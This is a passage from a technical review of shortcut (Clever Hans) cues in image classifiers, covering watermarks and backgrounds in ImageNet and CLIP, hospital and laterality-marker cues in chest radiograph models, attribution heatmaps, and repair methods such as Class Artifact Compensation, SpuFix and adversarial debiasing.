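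Clark and colleagues summarise the results with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor explains. The presence of a logo in the test photograph explained 45% to 67%, depending on the attribution method, while the choice between confounded and balanced training data explained at most 3%. Training data explained 8% to 31% when the analysis included networks trained without logos, but those networks differed mainly because they gave extra importance to an unfamiliar logo.

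A second experiment produced the opposite error. The researchers reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and retrained the networks on otherwise identical photographs. The confounded networks still relied on the logo. But under three of the five methods, including the ε version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the logo area received less importance when the bright logo was present than when it was absent. This is probably because the propagation rule multiplies each input by a weight, so a pixel with a value near zero gets almost no relevance, however much the network depends on it being near zero. A developer who trusted those heatmaps could have missed a shortcut that reduced the network's AUC by more than a tenth.

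### How far the challenge reaches

The conclusion about the horses survives this challenge because it doesn't depend on the heatmaps. Removing the tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's answers, and so did pasting it onto a car. Clark and colleagues discuss the case as though the only evidence were a highlighted watermark and the later discovery that it was more common on horse photographs. They also describe the task as telling horses from cars, and compare their networks to the ones in the 2019 paper, although the model that used the tag wasn't a neural network.

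Prominence alone doesn't explain one difference between the original heatmaps. Both models received the same tagged photograph, but only the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the tag. If heatmaps simply highlighted whatever was conspicuous, the network's heatmap should have highlighted it too. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different propagation rules for the two models. But the rule they used for the network, with the same settings, highlighted the logo in all three of Clark and colleagues' training conditions.

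The images may explain the difference. Clark and colleagues' logo covered about 12% of each picture, while the copyright tag covered only a small number of pixels. They also tested the logo on only one network design, trained from scratch on small images, so heatmaps may be more informative for other models.

Their measure also ignores whether importance was positive or negative, whereas the 2019 heatmaps separate evidence for "horse" from evidence against it. A logo that consistently pushed a network towards "dog" would be more suspicious than one that pushed it in both directions, but the two could get the same score. Some of the importance given to an unfamiliar logo may also be real. The AUC of the networks trained without logos fell from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on the balanced test, so the logo affected their answers even though they had never learned to use it as a cue.

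Heatmaps alone are still not enough to show that a network relies on a shortcut. In the cat and dog experiment, a bright logo on a heatmap gave almost no indication of whether the network used the logo as a shortcut. Sorting the heatmaps with SpRAy probably wouldn't help, because the logo was a dominant pattern across the heatmaps in all three conditions and could form its own group even for a network that handled it correctly.

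A mistaken diagnosis can also lead to a harmful repair. The balanced networks may have used the logo's pixels to subtract the logo from the picture and detect the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" such a network could make it less accurate. Testing the network on photographs with and without the logo, as they did, would have shown that it needed no repair.

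## Watermarks and backgrounds in ImageNet classifiers and CLIP

Researchers found the copyright tag in a benchmark small enough for them to check every class by hand. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and developers often start from a network trained on it when they build other classifiers. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019), Anders, Marinč and colleagues searched ImageNet for similar cues. The team, which included several of the people who had found the tag, later added repair methods and published the longer paper in 2022 as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

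### Ranking a thousand classes

The researchers made heatmaps for each class with VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, and grouped them using spectral relevance analysis. They chose which classes to inspect first by scoring how far apart each class's groups lay relative to the spread within each group. "Laptop" scored 4.77, much higher than "stethoscope" at 1.28, and "sliding door" scored lowest at 0.41. The laptop class contained a tight group of near-identical computer renderings of the same laptop lid.

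They then checked the ranking by looking through 103 classes themselves: the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the score predicted well which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets it did about as well as guessing, so a low score doesn't show that a class is free of such cues.

The suspicious cues included:

- a watermark in the bottom left corner of garbage trucks
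- a wooden mannequin head, and digitally rounded picture corners, in photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl)
- Chinese characters across the middle of cartons, and an Alibaba watermark at the bottom right
- a grey border around mountain bikes
- three puzzle patterns that someone had pasted digitally over ordinary photographs, in the class "jigsaw puzzle"
- men's upper bodies in the class "swimming trunks"

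The researchers found these cues without looking for any particular one. Some of the same patterns also appear in ImageNet's validation images, so the usual accuracy figure can't expose them. But a person still had to pick out the shortcuts at the end. In "swimming trunks", for example, the upper bodies formed only the third most distinctive group, behind two groups of good pictures of trunks.

The method can also miss a cue. In a trial with handwritten digits, the researchers coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit at a time. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits in that colour for an 8, but its heatmaps didn't separate into groups.

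### Adding and removing the cues

The 2019 paper reports both of Pfungst's tests for six of the ImageNet cues. The researchers pasted each cue onto photographs from other classes and painted it out of photographs that had it. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the predicted probability of the class the cue came from.

| Cue | Class | Cue added | Cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
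| Rounded corners | Stole | +0.04 | −18 |
| Mannequin head | Stole | +0.8 | −37 |
| Puzzle pattern 1 | Jigsaw puzzle | +1.6 | −1.5 |
| Puzzle pattern 2 | Jigsaw puzzle | +84 | −92 |
| Puzzle pattern 3 | Jigsaw puzzle | +95 | −93 |
| Grey border | Mountain bike | +0.01 | +2 |

Only two of the six cues could produce the wrong answer by themselves. The mannequin head and the rounded corners supported a prediction of "stole" when a stole was already there, though their removal figures come from just 13 and 10 photographs. The grey border had almost no effect in either test, even though the heatmaps had highlighted it. Anders and colleagues suggest this is because other classes, such as espresso makers, have similar borders.

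The two strongest cues also may not be spurious. A photograph of a panda with puzzle cuts drawn over it belongs in the class "jigsaw puzzle" only because of the cuts, and a person would also use them to classify it.

### Class Artifact Compensation

The 2022 paper's repair method, Class Artifact Compensation, starts by estimating a concept direction, v, for the cue at one layer. The researchers use images from a single class, and the heatmap groups help them label which ones contain the cue. They scale v to length 1. For an image with activations x, vᵀx then measures how strongly the cue is present.

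The *augmentative* version of the method adds the cue to images of every class and trains the network further, so that the cue no longer predicts any one class. The researchers can cut a watermark out of one photograph and paste it onto others. For a cue whose appearance varies more, such as a mannequin head, they mix v into the activations of half the training examples and retrain only the later layers.

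The *projective* version needs no further training of the network. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that gives every image the same cue reading as an average clean image, z. The step may move x only along v, so the new activations are x + tv for some number t. The new reading must equal vᵀz, and since vᵀv = 1, t has to be vᵀz − vᵀx. Substituting this gives the projection formula:

h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz

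The first term removes x's component along v, and the second adds back the component found in an average clean image.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, the concept direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the average clean image is z = (3, 4). The clean reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A watermarked photograph at x = (10, 5) has a reading of 10, which is 5 too high, so the step subtracts 5v = (3, 4) and moves the photograph to (7, 1).

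The method can also do damage. If the first activation mostly measured the truck, the photograph has lost some evidence of the truck along with the watermark, because v wasn't purely a watermark direction. The method also changes images that never had a watermark. For example, a clean image at (10, 0) has a reading of 6 and moves to (9.4, −0.8).

### What the repairs changed on ImageNet

The first trial used the garbage-truck watermark. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of VGG-16 on garbage trucks and four other classes. They trained the ordinary version on the original photographs and the repaired version on the same photographs with the watermark added to all of them. On the original test photographs, the ordinary version classified 98.2% correctly and the repaired version 99.8%. With the watermark on every test photograph, the ordinary version fell to 96.4% and the repaired version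 stayed at 99.8%.

This trial had only 250 test photographs, so the 1.6-point gain on the originals amounts to four photographs. When the researchers repeated the repair with 100 classes, it made almost no difference on photographs with or without the watermark.

Results for other cues in the larger trial were mixed. When every test photograph carried the puzzle pattern, the ordinary network's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network still classified about half of them correctly. The repair clearly helped with the Chinese characters on cartons and helped slightly with the mannequin head. It made no visible difference with the rounded corners or the Alibaba watermark, which had barely affected the network before the repair. None of these repairs noticeably lowered accuracy on the original photographs.

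To test the projective version, the researchers added the mannequin-head direction to the activations of every test image at one layer. The average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, and the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53 (scores are scaled so that each image's largest is 1). Projection brought the two scores back to 0.87 and 0.11. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because it used the same direction to add and remove the cue. They therefore also used heatmaps to check that the direction matched the mannequin head.

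They don't expect projection to make a network generalise better, because it doesn't adapt the weights to use better evidence. They recommend it mainly for getting a fairer estimate of how well a model performs without the cue.

### Shirt collars in a face dataset

The researchers also tried projection on a network they had trained to classify faces as male or female, using a collection of photographs called Adience. The network's accuracy was 94.02%. Many of the men in the photographs wear shirt collars and few of the women do, so the network used collars as evidence that a face was male. Biases in models trained on Adience were already known, and the researchers picked the example images by hand, so this was a test of the repair rather than a discovery.

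The repair made the network rely less on collars in photographs of men, but didn't do so reliably for women, the people it was meant to help. In one example, a woman's collar became more important. The concept direction came from photographs of men alone because there were too few of women with collars. The direction also seems to have picked up uncovered ears, and in one photograph the network treated a pearl necklace as a collar.

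Projection at the latest of the three layers tested corrected 8.4% of the men whom the network had misclassified, but caused errors on 0.4% of the men it had classified correctly. For women, the figures were 3.1% and 0.9%. Overall accuracy fell because the network had been right far more often than wrong. The paper has no test on faces where collars aren't informative.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

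Anders and colleagues looked closely at a selection of ImageNet classes. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000, but only for features they call harmful, meaning that the feature alone is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object isn't there.

Their method works on the last step of a network, which computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of activations (2,048 in the network they searched). They multiplied each activation by its weight for the class, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the training images of that class differ. This splits the score, f(x), into a contribution from each component, α₁(x), α₂(x) and so on, plus a constant. For "hummingbird", one component responded to red bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the training photographs.

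The researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise a component's contribution, so they could see what the component represented. This produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network but recognisable shapes in an *adversarially robust* one, which is trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, so they used a robust network. If the resulting image showed a bird feeder with no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the component was probably harmful.

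A program chose ten components per class, and one researcher judged them from the generated image, five training photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and produced 337 features. A second person checked them and kept 322, from 233 of the 1,000 classes.

The researchers confirmed such features by searching a collection of 9 million images for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Using real photographs avoids the artificial look of pasted cues. Graffiti led classifiers to predict "freight car", eucalyptus leaves led them to predict "koala", and they labeled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees. An earlier search of ImageNet had found one of these features, the water jets that lead classifiers to mistake fountains for fireboats, but not the graffiti, the leaves or the feeder.

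For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 photographs each into a test set called Spurious ImageNet. A model's score is its AUC averaged over the 100 classes. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the probability that the model rates a picture of a hummingbird as more likely to be a hummingbird than a picture with only a feeder. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by keeping only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong.

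Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts the contributions of the harmful components, S, whenever they are positive:

f_fixed(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the components l in S

If a feeder contributes 5 to a hummingbird score of 9, the repaired score is 4. The method needs no retraining, and the researchers applied it to other networks by finding the direction in each that best tracked the original component.

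In the robust network, SpuFix raised the AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of that loss desirable. In classes such as "puck", the object is often outside the cropped test image, so the network could only have classified those images correctly by using a spurious cue.

Stronger models gained much less from the repair. ConvNeXt-L, with 84.8% accuracy, went from 0.803 to 0.819, and a classifier built on CLIP, with 88.2% accuracy, went from 0.912 to 0.914. A larger set of labels helped far more. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.910 without any repair when it had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a bigger collection with separate labels for bird feeders and eucalyptus.

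The search is still strong evidence for the value of inspection, because it found hundreds of cues with about two days of human work. The readable network was much less accurate than the models people use, but many of the cues it revealed also caused errors in those models. A developer could therefore use a readable network to find faults in the data and deploy a different one.

### Encoders trained without class labels

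Many image classifiers are now built on an *encoder*, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers (its *representation*) without having learned a fixed set of classes. One of the best known, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from pictures and their captions on the internet. Training made each picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. A developer can fit a simple classifier to an encoder's representations, so a shortcut in the encoder may affect every classifier built on it.

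Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, looked for such shortcuts. An encoder has no class score to explain, so they explained why it treats two pictures as similar. The similarity of pictures x and x′ is the dot product of their representations, Σₖ Φₖ(x)Φₖ(x′). Their method, BiLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to each number Φₖ in both pictures and multiplies the results:

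Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) × Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′))

Rᵢⱼ is how much patch i of the first picture and patch j of the second jointly contribute to the similarity. Lines drawn between the pairs of patches with the largest values show what the encoder has matched.

In CLIP, the lines between two images of garbage trucks connected the logos in the bottom left corners. According to a footnote in the paper, Anders and colleagues had already reported this cue. In photographs of fish, CLIP and two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

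The researchers then fitted classifiers for 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers with the logo on every picture, and the fish classifiers only on pictures that included people, with the classes rebalanced. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows results for a network of the same design trained on class labels.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish with people |
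|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP, repaired | 85.2 | 85.0 | – | – |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The logo lowered CLIP's score by 4.5 points but hardly affected the network trained with labels, which fits the weak effect that Anders and colleagues measured in VGG-16. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's drop to how it was trained. Text in a picture often helps match the picture with its caption, so CLIP became unusually sensitive to text. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match different crops of the same photograph, and detecting a person in the middle is often enough to do that.

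To repair CLIP, the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. This recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on trucks without lowering accuracy on the original pictures, though it would presumably lower performance on tasks where reading text is useful. They report no repair for the fish classifiers. Some of those classifiers' drop in accuracy may come from harder pictures, since the network trained with labels lost 2 points on them.

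PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, showed a similar reliance on text. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, but BiLRP showed that the encoder matched pairs of COVID-19 images by their written annotations. The overall accuracy hid a false-positive rate of 40% (10 of only 25 images) on X-rays from the more varied of the two data sources. Breaking down the results by source would have revealed this weakness without inspecting the model, but not the likely cause.

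### Defect detectors and image resizing

The same paper describes a cue that would have been hard to see in ordinary heatmaps. Factories use *anomaly detectors* to spot faulty products. A simple kind, which the paper calls D2Neighbors, flags any picture that differs too much from pictures of good products. An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every detector it examined sometimes gave the right answer for the wrong reason.

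Heatmaps for D2Neighbors mostly highlighted the defects but also spread over the background. When the researchers split the heatmaps by spatial frequency, they found that the background part came mainly from very fine detail. This suggested that the detector would perform worse if the fine detail changed, so they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out fine detail. The share of defects missed rose from 4% to 26%, and the F1 score, which combines how many defects a detector finds with how many of its alarms are right, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

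Slightly blurring the input raised the F1 score to 0.93 under the new conditions and 0.94 under the old ones. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, improved from 0.85 to 0.96 under the new conditions and from 0.92 to 0.97 under the old ones. The cue was pure noise, so removing it helped even on the original test.

### Switching off CLIP's background heads

CLIP also offers another way in, because its representation of a picture shares a space with its representations of text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to label parts of the network in words. They studied versions of CLIP built as transformers, in which each layer has several *attention heads*, units that gather information from different parts of the picture. The final representation is a sum of contributions:

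M(I) = Σ c(l, h) + the rest

Here M(I) is the representation of image I, and c(l, h) is what head h in layer l adds to it directly. Most of the direct effect comes from the last four layers.

Each contribution is a point in the shared space, so the researchers could compare it with text descriptions. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT. It picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many pictures, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", so it seems to deal with shape. Other heads' descriptions concerned colours, counting or places. Some heads had no clear role.

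The researchers then tried to stop CLIP from using backgrounds on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on artificial backgrounds described earlier. They used the descriptions to mark every head that seemed to represent a location, then replaced each marked head's contribution with its average over many pictures. CLIP had not been trained on Waterbirds and classified each picture by comparing it with the class names. For comparison, the researchers switched off ten heads at random and reported the best of five attempts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

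| Version of CLIP | Before | Random heads off | Location heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

The paper's headline result is a 25.2-point gain for ViT-L. Switching off random heads gained 10 points, so about 15 points depend on choosing the right heads. The other two versions gained only 5 or 6 points more than with random heads, and the largest version still scored below chance in its worst group.

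This cue was known before the model was inspected. The creators of Waterbirds had planted the backgrounds, and Gandelsman and colleagues describe their method as a way to reduce known spurious cues. Inspection allowed a repair that needed no training or pictures sorted by background, only someone who knew that backgrounds were the problem and could recognise the heads responsible.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises an objection to this kind of repair. It reports that some of CLIP's internal states represent the link between a background and a type of bird, while others represent the background itself. TextSpan's descriptions don't make clear which of the two a head contains, and switching off a head that represents the background erases CLIP's information about it. Losing that information does no harm when the task is to name the bird, but it could if the same encoder might also be used to distinguish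 a lake from a forest.

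## Hospital markers and data-source cues in chest radiographs

The COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP matched X-rays by the writing on them. Chest radiographs contain many such cues. Staff place a small metal *laterality marker* in the corner of the image to show which side of the patient is which, and the style of these markers varies between hospitals, as do the X-ray machines and image-processing software. The share of patients with a given disease also differs between hospitals, so a model trained on radiographs from several hospitals can raise its score by identifying where each one came from.

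### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital, and an Indiana hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the radiographs were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers suggest that Mount Sinai's rate was higher because most of its images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and because its labelling software counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

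They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUC on images held out from training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.815 in Indiana, a warning sign that appeared before anyone had looked inside a network. Its scores within each hospital are just as suspicious. At Mount Sinai, it did no better than the network trained there alone (0.805 versus 0.802), and at NIH it did slightly worse than the network trained only there (0.733 versus 0.750). Its pooled score was far higher than its score at either hospital, even though training on both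 had not made it better at telling sick patients from healthy ones within the same hospital.

The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 radiographs there were positive. The 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 is 0.745 to 0.885. The scores also don't show that pooling the data did harm, since the network trained on the pooled data still had the highest score of the three in Indiana. The danger was that a hospital might buy such a model expecting it to score 0.931 on the hospital's own radiographs.

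### What the hospital alone predicts

Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC on the pooled test images was 0.861.

The published counts give almost the same figure. At Mount Sinai, 14,515 of 42,396 radiographs were positive, and at NIH, 1,353 of 112,120. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5% of all the positives, and NIH supplied 79.9% of all the negatives. The AUC depends on how the rule ranks random pairs of one positive and one negative, with ties counting as half. There are four kinds of pair:

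| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | Result of the rule | Adds to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731 | Right | 0.731 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.201 = 0.184 | Tie | 0.092 |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.068 | Tie | 0.034 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017 | Wrong | 0 |
| **Total** | | 1.000 | | **0.857** |

The small remaining difference arises because the test images from Mount Sinai had a slightly higher share of positives, about 36%.

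The same table can explain the 0.931. Suppose a network always ranks Mount Sinai above NIH, and reads the lungs only to break the ties. If it breaks them as well as the jointly trained network did within each hospital, its AUC is

0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

The network scored almost exactly the same. Sorting by hospital would therefore be enough to explain the whole improvement, though the match doesn't prove that the network worked this way.

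### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital a radiograph came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

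The researchers then inspected the hospital-recognition network with activation maps. They divided each image into a grid of 49 regions and used each region's activations to calculate how strongly that region alone indicated each hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, and on individual images the maps highlighted the laterality markers.

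These maps don't come from the pneumonia network, so they can't show that it used the markers. But they suggest that painting out the markers would achieve little, because most parts of the image reveal the hospital.

### Changing the link between hospital and disease

An experiment on the training data provides the evidence that pneumonia networks use the hospital an X-ray came from as a cue. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from one hospital and half from another. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group.

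| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the disease, the network did equally well on both tests. The more informative the hospital became, the better the network did on the pooled test and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are again imprecise, and the confidence intervals for the balanced group and the most unequal one overlap. But the pattern holds in both directions, which is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital. The experiment doesn't show which image features the networks used to recognise the hospital.

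Zech and colleagues did not repair their original model, but their balanced group gives some indication of what a repair could gain. Its network scored 0.732 in Indiana, compared with 0.641 for the most unequal group. The original network, trained on all the unbalanced data, scored 0.815 there. It had far more images to learn from, so a developer who balanced the hospitals by discarding images could easily lose more performance than they gained.

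### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the data made detection too easy. The positive images typically came from one source and the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. The researchers call this *worst-case confounding*.

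The researchers trained their own networks in the same way as the published models instead of examining those models directly. They used 408 positive radiographs, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. When tested on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This loss was presumably measured relative to chance, because halving a near-perfect AUC would leave it at about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

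The Spanish data seemed safer to train on because the positive and negative images came from the same region and the same research team had published both sets. Networks trained on them did just as well on internal tests but also did poorly on the other dataset. Simpler models had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that spurious cues were the best explanation, and then looked for them in two ways.

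**Saliency maps** are attribution maps for images. The version used here, Expected Gradients, compares a radiograph with many COVID-negative reference images. The score for pixel i is

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the radiograph, x′ is a reference image and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the two images, measures how sensitive the output f is to the pixel in the blend, and multiplies this by the pixel's difference between the radiograph and the reference. For example, if a marker pixel has a brightness of 1, the references average 0.2 there, and the output rises by 3 for each unit of brightness, the pixel scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

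The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19.

The second method, CycleGAN, uses generative networks. One network learns to turn negative radiographs into images that look like positive ones, and another learns the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish these altered images from real ones, which forces the first two to improve. Converting an image and then converting it back must also reproduce the original, which discourages needless changes. The changes the networks make therefore suggest how the two sets of images differ.

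To make a patient look COVID-positive, the network made the lungs more opaque, a real sign of the disease. It also often added or removed laterality markers and written annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

CycleGAN learns from the images without using the classifiers' internals, so by itself it can only find cues in the data. When the researchers gave the classifiers the altered images, they reliably switched to the opposite answer. This shows that the alterations included most of what the classifiers relied on, but it doesn't show how much of that was lung and how much was marker.

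### Swapping the markers

To separate the two, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative radiograph. The model's log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies them by about a million.

Pasting anything into a radiograph might change a network's output, so the researchers repeated the exchange with 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, none of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did.

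Another test concerned posture, as patients' shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the positive images. Moving a negative patient's shoulders up to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, again more than 996 of 1,000 random patches did.

The random patches make these tests more rigorous than the edits to the horse photographs, which had no such comparison. But the reported figures come from one pair of images for the markers and one image for the shoulders. They show that the cues can have a very large effect, but not how many predictions depended on them.

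Inspection contributed more here than in the pneumonia study, because the researchers applied it to the disease classifiers and it identified cues that they then confirmed. But they were already suspicious because of how the data was collected, and the external test had revealed the failure. They didn't repair the networks. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave says that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes that remain unclear.

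### Can a shortcut survive a move to a new hospital?

DeGrave and colleagues also argue that a good external score can come from shortcuts. If more men than women test positive at both the old hospital and the new one, a model that recognises men will seem to work at both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

A shortcut can carry over like this only if the network uses the cue, it can detect the cue in the new hospital's images, and the cue is linked to the disease in the same direction there. The researchers have some evidence of all three conditions for the patient's position, but for sex they show only that networks can detect it at new hospitals.

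Earlier work from the same laboratory shows that a cue can be detectable in a radiograph without a network using it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained a network to recognise a patient's sex from a radiograph almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9997. But when they tried to predict sex from a pneumonia network's score for each patient, they did no better than chance. Men and women in that dataset had pneumonia equally often, so using sex would not have improved the pneumonia network's predictions.

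Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained a pneumonia network on data in which 90% of the positive images had been taken from one direction, either front to back or back to front. They reversed this link between direction and pneumonia in the test images, and the network's AUC was 0.20, far worse than guessing. A network trained and tested without the link scored 0.76. The shortcut would have helped if the test images had kept the link from the training data.

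So DeGrave and colleagues are right that an external test can miss a shortcut. Their claim about a "minority" is less well supported, because they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from cues that carried over. Zech and colleagues raise a similar concern about collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and a network that learns to detect the tube could do well at every hospital but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Like the asthma finding, this shortcut arises from medical care, so testing at another hospital may not expose it.

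DeGrave and colleagues recommend that developers also be required to use explanation methods before a model reaches patients. Whether saliency maps are suitable depends on what they are used for. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested them as a warning for individual patients. They trained two networks at NIH and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped identify mistakes.

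Measuring how much the maps concentrated on the chest barely improved an error detector based on the network's own confidence, never raising its AUC by more than 0.011. In one of the two networks, greater concentration on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so adding the measure to a detector calibrated at NIH made it worse in Hanoi.

This doesn't contradict the COVID-19 study, which used maps to find a cue shared by many images and then tested the cue separately. Janizek says in the Allen School article that problems only become clear "once you look at many images". Even then, some cues have no visible location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can recognise sex from X-rays in ways that people can't see. It therefore proposes an automated method that ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset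 and checks whether the disease model's ranking resembles that of a model trained to predict sex.

### Balancing the sources

Janizek and colleagues tried to correct for one cue, the direction of the X-ray. Hospitals usually take front-to-back images with portable machines, for patients too sick to move, so in most places pneumonia is more common in those images than in others. In their Stanford training data, it was about half as common (2.1% compared with 3.9%). A network that learned to associate front-to-back images with less pneumonia could therefore make errors on data from other hospitals.

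The researchers chose the cue from medical knowledge. To confirm that the pneumonia network used it, they trained a small second network to predict the direction from the pneumonia score alone, which it did much better than chance. Saliency maps were less useful because the pixels that revealed the direction were spread over the whole image, including the lungs.

Their repair trains the two networks against each other. The second network, or *adversary*, tries to guess the direction from the score, and the pneumonia network minimises

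error in predicting pneumonia − adversary's error in predicting direction

It therefore does best when its scores predict the disease but contain no information the adversary can use. The table compares this repair with three simpler ones, using images from another hospital system as the external test. It reports AUCs averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Internal (Stanford) | External |
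|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Direction given as an extra input, then averaged out | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Images deleted until pneumonia rates match | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Training examples reweighted | 0.685 | 0.648 |

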